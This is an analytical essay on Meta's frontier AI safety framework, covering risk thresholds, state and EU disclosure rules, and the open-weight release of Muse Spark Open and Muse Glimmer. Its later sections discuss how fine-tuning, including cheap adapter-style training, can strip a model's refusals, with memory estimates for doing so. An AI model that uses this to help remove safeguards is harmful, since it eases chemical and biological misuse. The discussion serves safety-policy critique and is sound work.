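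Meta did the same in April 2026. Its evidence on misuse is the refusal scores. On theft, it spends about a page describing an inventory of its weights, limits on who can access them, and constant monitoring for intruders, but it gives no test results. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's security could help thieves. But Meta can't make this case for safety with Muse Spark Open, because it gives the weights away. It has to show either that the model's abilities are not dangerous or that its safeguards survive retraining, and Meta doesn't say in the announcement which it relied on.

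Other reviewers focused on Meta's 2025 framework. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* described the commitments as "very high-level", much like OpenAI's, and the thresholds for hacking as very high. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* called the thresholds ambiguous and narrow. It criticized the rule that a model crossed a threshold only if it had every ability needed for a threat, because a model that helped with a single important step might escape the stricter safeguards.

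That criticism was fair, and the 2026 framework answers at least part of it, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack without supplying everything the attacker needs. Ho and Berg, in their review of biological risk tests for the research organisation Epoch AI, doubted that benchmarks are a good measure of how much a model helps amateurs. That doubt is harder to answer by publishing more, because if they are right, even a complete set of benchmark scores would be a poor measure of that help.

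### What the law requires Meta to publish

The Center for AI Policy also complained that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

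SB 53 also requires a company to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part by the time it releases a new model of this size. A model card can contain these summaries. The company may leave out information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

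Meta is well above the law's revenue threshold. If Muse Spark was also above the computing threshold, its summaries were due on April 8, not April 28. Meta's launch-day post described the tests and conclusions in general terms, which may have been enough, depending on how much detail the law requires in a summary. The model card for Muse Spark Open could satisfy the law even though the full report is not yet out.

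New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster incident reports are welcome, but they come after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace evidence gathered before a model's release.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, and keep technical documents that the European Commission can demand. They don't have to publish their test results. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission a report on each model and, where necessary, publish a summary. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

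A company could keep its sample size secret under all of these rules. It could probably satisfy California's rules with a truthful summary that it ran an uplift study and found no significant uplift, which is nearly all Meta reported in 2024. European officials could ask for the missing figures, but outside researchers would have to trust the officials' judgement of them.

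## Whether Meta would withhold a model

California now requires Meta to follow its own framework, including its rules for dangerous models. In 2025, those rules were to stop developing a critical-risk model and not to release a high-risk one, and they seemed to allow no exceptions. Since April 2026, Meta can proceed in both cases if its safeguards work.

### What each risk level requires

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
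|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Access to a critical-risk model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Access to a high-risk model | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" and security protections |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | "Release" | "Deploy" |
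| Who decides | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The labels make the change look larger than it was. Under the 2025 rules, Meta would have paused work on a critical-risk model, looked for safeguards, and resumed once it had adequate ones. For a high-risk model, "do not release" meant holding it back until Meta had reduced the risk to moderate, after which Meta could presumably release it. In the same document, Meta also promised to weigh benefits against risks for every model below the critical level, including the high-risk models it had ruled out releasing.

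The 2026 version explicitly states that Meta will deploy a high-risk or critical-risk model only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

### A weaker promise or a stricter one

The case that Meta weakened its promise is strongest at the critical level. The default in 2025 was to stop development, but the 2026 table lets it continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase the table does not define. Elsewhere, the same document sets a stricter condition, that safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta were in a hurry, it could follow the looser passage. The limits on access are also vaguer, since "heightened access controls" could mean access for a dozen people or several hundred.

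However, Meta concedes that protecting a critical-risk model properly would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because too many people need to work with it. This comes close to admitting that work would have to stop for a while regardless of the label.

The argument that the new rules are stricter, though they sound milder, is that they have a lower threshold and so affect far more models. Almost no model would have met the 2025 "uniquely enable" test, but Meta rated Muse Spark high under the 2026 test of substantial contribution.

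The 2026 rules look stricter in practice for a model that Meta runs on its own servers. Meta had to build safeguards for Muse Spark and show that they worked, whereas under the old test it might have argued that rival models were just as useful to an attacker. Whether the rules are also stricter for a downloadable model depends on whether a safeguard that users can remove still counts.

The framework also gives Meta an alternative to withholding a model entirely. A model can reach the critical level if it poses a risthat Meta cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context". If no safeguard would remain effective after an open release, Meta can change that context by keeping the weights private and offering the model through an app. If Meta ever withholds anything because of chemical or biological risk, it will probably withhold the weights but still let people use the model.

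### Who decides

In 2025, an unnamed leadership team approved releases. Meta now gives the decision to two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who assign the risk level before safeguards. After a review of the residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place), either official can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve deployment. But another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment.

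Naming the officials is an improvement because it tells outsiders who is responsible. But the Chief AI Officer supervises the director, and nothing in the framework lets the director block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also promotes the company's models. He announced the release of Muse Spark Open on X, calling it the most capable open-weight model from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

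Meta does not need any outside body's agreement to release a model, but it has some internal checks. A separate governance team periodically reviews its risk management, and the board oversees compliance. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to the governance team, but also to the two officials whose decisions they may concern.

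In both versions, the decision-makers at the final review can approve the model, request more information or require more safeguards, but refusal is not a listed outcome. They could hold a model back indefinitely by asking for more safeguards, without having to record a decision to withhold it. Meta may therefore have shelved a model without anyone outside the company knowing, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that it never would.

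### The Llama models and the first high rating

There is no sign that any Llama model came near a threshold. Meta had no published thresholds when it released Llama 3. By the time it released Llama 4, its rules prohibited releasing a high-risk model, so the release implies that Meta rated Llama 4 as moderate risk.

Llama 4 would probably have passed under the later rules too. Muse Glimmer, the small open model that Meta released in August 2026, scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick on five of the six chemical and biological tests for which Meta has published both models' results. Maverick did better only on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. Meta still rated Glimmer's risk as moderate or lower.

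Muse Spark was the first model that Meta is known to have rated high risk. Meta launched it on April 8, 2026, the day after publishing new rules. The new rules did not obviously make the launch easier, although the timing looks convenient. They made a high rating more likely. The old rules would probably have allowed the launch too, because Meta's tests found that refusals reduced the risk to moderate.

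Meta did the same with Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1. Meta ran all three models on servers it controlled. It added safeguards after each high rating, as intended under the framework, but none of these cases tested whether Meta would give up a release it wanted.

### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Some secondary accounts attribute Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights to chemical and biological risk. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns* is one of them, but it is an AI-written summary of a single source. *Life After Llama*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a commercial interpretation, that Meta was investing in abilities its own products needed and positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

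Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch the model but does not explain why the weights stayed private. It does show that Meta had a sufficient safety reason to withhold them, whether or not that was the actual reason. The low risk rating after safeguards depended partly on filters around the model and on monitoring of users, and neither would have applied to downloaded weights.

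The closest thing to a stated reason came from Wang in October. Kitson, drawing on a Bloomberg report, writes that Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is a general policy, not a finding about biology, and it is unclear how much each reason counts.

The timing of later releases is a rough test of whether Meta would withhold a model. In September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On October 12, it introduced its most capable models yet and sold access to them through an API, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later, it published the weights of a Muse Spark model.

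Meta's later release of an open version is roughly what one would expect if business was the main reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, since giving away the older model cost Meta less once it had something better to sell. If biological risk was the main reason, something must have reduced that risk between April and October. The extra safety training that Meta gave the open version might have done so, but Meta would have to show that the training still works after someone tries to remove it. The pattern fits the business explanation somewhat better, though both reasons may well have mattered.

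European law probably explains little of Meta's strategy. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, which Kitson connects to that strategy, but the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

Keeping a model closed for a while has some safety value even if the motive is commercial. People had used Muse Spark models through Meta's services for six months before Meta published the weights of any model that size, which gave the company time to see how users tried to misuse the models. Meta could strengthen its case for the open release by reporting what it saw.

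### Zuckerberg's changing case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his main case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, and that harm should be judged against what someone could quickly find with a search engine. Meta's uplift study used the same comparison.

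Zuckerberg also had a business argument for releasing weights, which was that Meta did not depend on selling access to models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes him as saying that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". That was a good reason to believe Meta would keep publishing weights, but it is much weaker now that Meta sells access to Muse Spark and Muse Wonder. Fortune (2026) notes that Llama gave Meta influence with developers while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

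In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta would not open-source a model if its abilities changed so much that doing so became irresponsible. He made this caveat more prominent in a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Wang, so it also had new commercial reasons for caution.

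In August 2026 Meta again emphasized open release. Zuckerberg's essay "The Future is for Everyone" argued for distributing advanced AI widely instead of leaving it to a few companies or governments, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. Meta also announced that it would publish the weights of a Muse Spark model "in the coming weeks", and did so about nine weeks later.

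By October he was suggesting on the Sources podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Kitson contrasts this remark with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because a model that anyone can use through a paid service is not secret, even if nobody can download it. But his argument against concentrated control also applies to Meta's closed models.

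Zuckerberg's general position has changed less over these two and a half years than the headlines suggest. He favors publishing models widely, with exceptions for safety, but he does not name in any of these statements a chemical or biological test result that would make Meta withhold a model's weights.

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and a compressed version fits on a good consumer graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Meta was therefore publishing a weaker model derived from one it had rated high.

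The framework did not require a full assessment. Because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B* explains, it does not count as frontier AI. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and published these scores:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 33% |
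| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 31% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 22% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | – |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | – |

Gemma and Qwen are open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, and Kimi K3 is a much larger one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Meta concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open models, and was therefore unlikely to make new threats possible.

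The scores support that comparison. Gemma beat Glimmer on four of the six tests, and Kimi K3 beat Glimmer on all six. But Glimmer also beat the human experts on all three troubleshooting tests, so the moderate rating must rest on the moving baseline of other open models and on Meta's tests of the bottlenecks in an attack, rather than on a lack of expert knowledge. The bottleneck tests also produced a rating of moderate or lower, but the card does not give their scores, which would be the best evidence for the release.

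The card does not mention testing a retrained copy. Meta has promised such tests for open releases, but the framework containing that promise does not cover Glimmer. This gap is awkward because small models are the easiest to retrain, which would also have made the test easy for Meta to run.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a much harder case. Meta released it to everyone, though it had repeatedly rated models in the same line high before safeguards. PyTorch notes that it shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, a newer closed model that was six weeks old at the time. The base model comes from the first and longest stage of training, when a language model picks up most of its knowledge, including its knowledge of biology.

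Meta gave the open version additional safety training. The announcement refers readers to a companion post, "Developing capable models responsibly", for considerations specific to open weights, but does not mention testing a retrained copy of the model.

The rating before safeguards, which the announcement leaves out, was probably high. Muse Spark 1.1 was rated high in July, and Muse Spark Open comes from version 1.2, which followed in August. Under the April framework, Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications has the same risk level as the original. Extra safety training cannot lower the rating before safeguards, because it is a safeguard. Meta could have reached a different rating under its newest framework, but it would need to explain what had changed.

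*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the model card as saying that safety training makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses people who run the model without the filters, but people who retrain it pose a different threat.

Lambert also reports that many observers suspected the safety training had damaged the model, because it performed worse than Muse Spark 1.3. He thinks the right comparison is Muse Spark 1.2, and he puts the loss against that version at about one point on a general index of model ability. Meta therefore seems to have accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for better safeguards, which counts in its favour. Lambert's main complaint is about the licence rather than the risk.

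### Whether refusals can last

Meta attributed the original Muse Spark's refusals to filtered training data, safety training, and filters around the model. The data filtering is the hardest of these for someone with the weights to undo, but Muse Spark still outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions despite it, so the model clearly had a great deal of relevant knowledge.

The best argument for counting refusals is that retraining a model this large is expensive. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open needs about 816 gigabytes of memory to run, so it fits on two Apple computers with 512 gigabytes each. Fully retraining it with standard methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 13,000 gigabytes, which would require more than 160 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few amateurs have access to that many. Meta's April framework lets evaluators consider such costs.

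Cheaper training methods weaken this argument considerably. They leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, so they need much less memory than full retraining. Only one person has to do this training, since novices like Dana and Luis could download the resulting model or rent access to it.

The licence adds little protection. It includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The terms may influence a business, but they would not deter someone planning a chemical attack.

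Refusals could still count as a lasting safeguard if Meta showed that they were hard to remove. Meta could have a skilled team retrain the model on several budgets, then measure how often it refuses and how well it does on the bottleneck tests. If the model refused 95% of hazardous requests as published but 10% after an afternoon of retraining on 100 examples, the safeguard would be temporary, and the rating after safeguards should be the same as the rating before them. If removing the refusals took weeks on a large cluster and also made the model worse at biology, Meta would have a real argument for counting them as a lasting safeguard.

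Meta could also count retraining as one of the attacks in its framework's refusal criteria, which set a minimum of 40%. The criteria would then test whether a model still refuses after retraining, as they need to for an open model. Few current models would be likely to pass.

### The argument from Chinese models

Muse Spark Open has no safeguard that survives retraining, so the best argument for releasing it is that it adds little to what attackers can already download. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have dominated open-weight AI for the past couple of years. Lambert calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but ranks it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had been available since July and GLM-5.3 since August.

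General ability is an imperfect guide to biological ability, but Meta's own scores support the same conclusion. Kimi K3 outscored the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the Glimmer card and scored lower on the other three. Muse Spark 1.1 outscored Kimi K3 on three of the four tests for which Meta has reported both scores, mostly by only a few points. An attacker would probably gain little by choosing an unrestricted Muse Spark Open over Kimi K3.

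Most open models also refuse far fewer hazardous biology requests than Meta's do, judging by Reflection's tests. If developers switch from one of those models to Muse Spark Open, some casual misuse may become harder. PyTorch calls Muse Spark Open "a top open source choice for safety", which is plausible for the version Meta published.

One good reason not to rely too heavily on this defence is that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, as Lambert finds. More users lead to more modified copies, more advice on running them and more companies offering cheap access, which could also help an attacker. The effect is probably small for a determined attacker, who would use whichever model worked best.

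A bigger problem is that Meta may have been inconsistent. In April, it rated Muse Spark high even though an open model did about as well on the bottleneck tests. If Meta treated the existence of Kimi K3 as a reason to publish in October, it applied a more lenient standard to a release it could not reverse than to one it could. Other developers could also point to existing models to justify a release. According to Kitson, Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and they could now cite it as the baseline for their own next release.

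Competition also makes it harder for Meta to withhold a model, since Wang wants the centre of open-source development to stay in the United States. That is a serious reason to publish, but it does not make the model less dangerous, and under the framework Meta is supposed to judge the danger separately.

Withholding weights would do the most good when a model is well ahead of any downloadable model. Meta already keeps such models closed. Lambert places Muse Wonder close to the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and at its launch Meta had not said whether it would ever publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). But Meta also has a commercial reason to keep Muse Wonder closed, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do for safety alone.

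A better test is a model that Meta wants to publish and has rated high before safeguards. Muse Spark Open was probably such a model, and Meta published it. Whether the framework failed in this case depends mostly on how dangerous the model becomes when someone removes its refusals. Meta promised in April to measure this for open releases.
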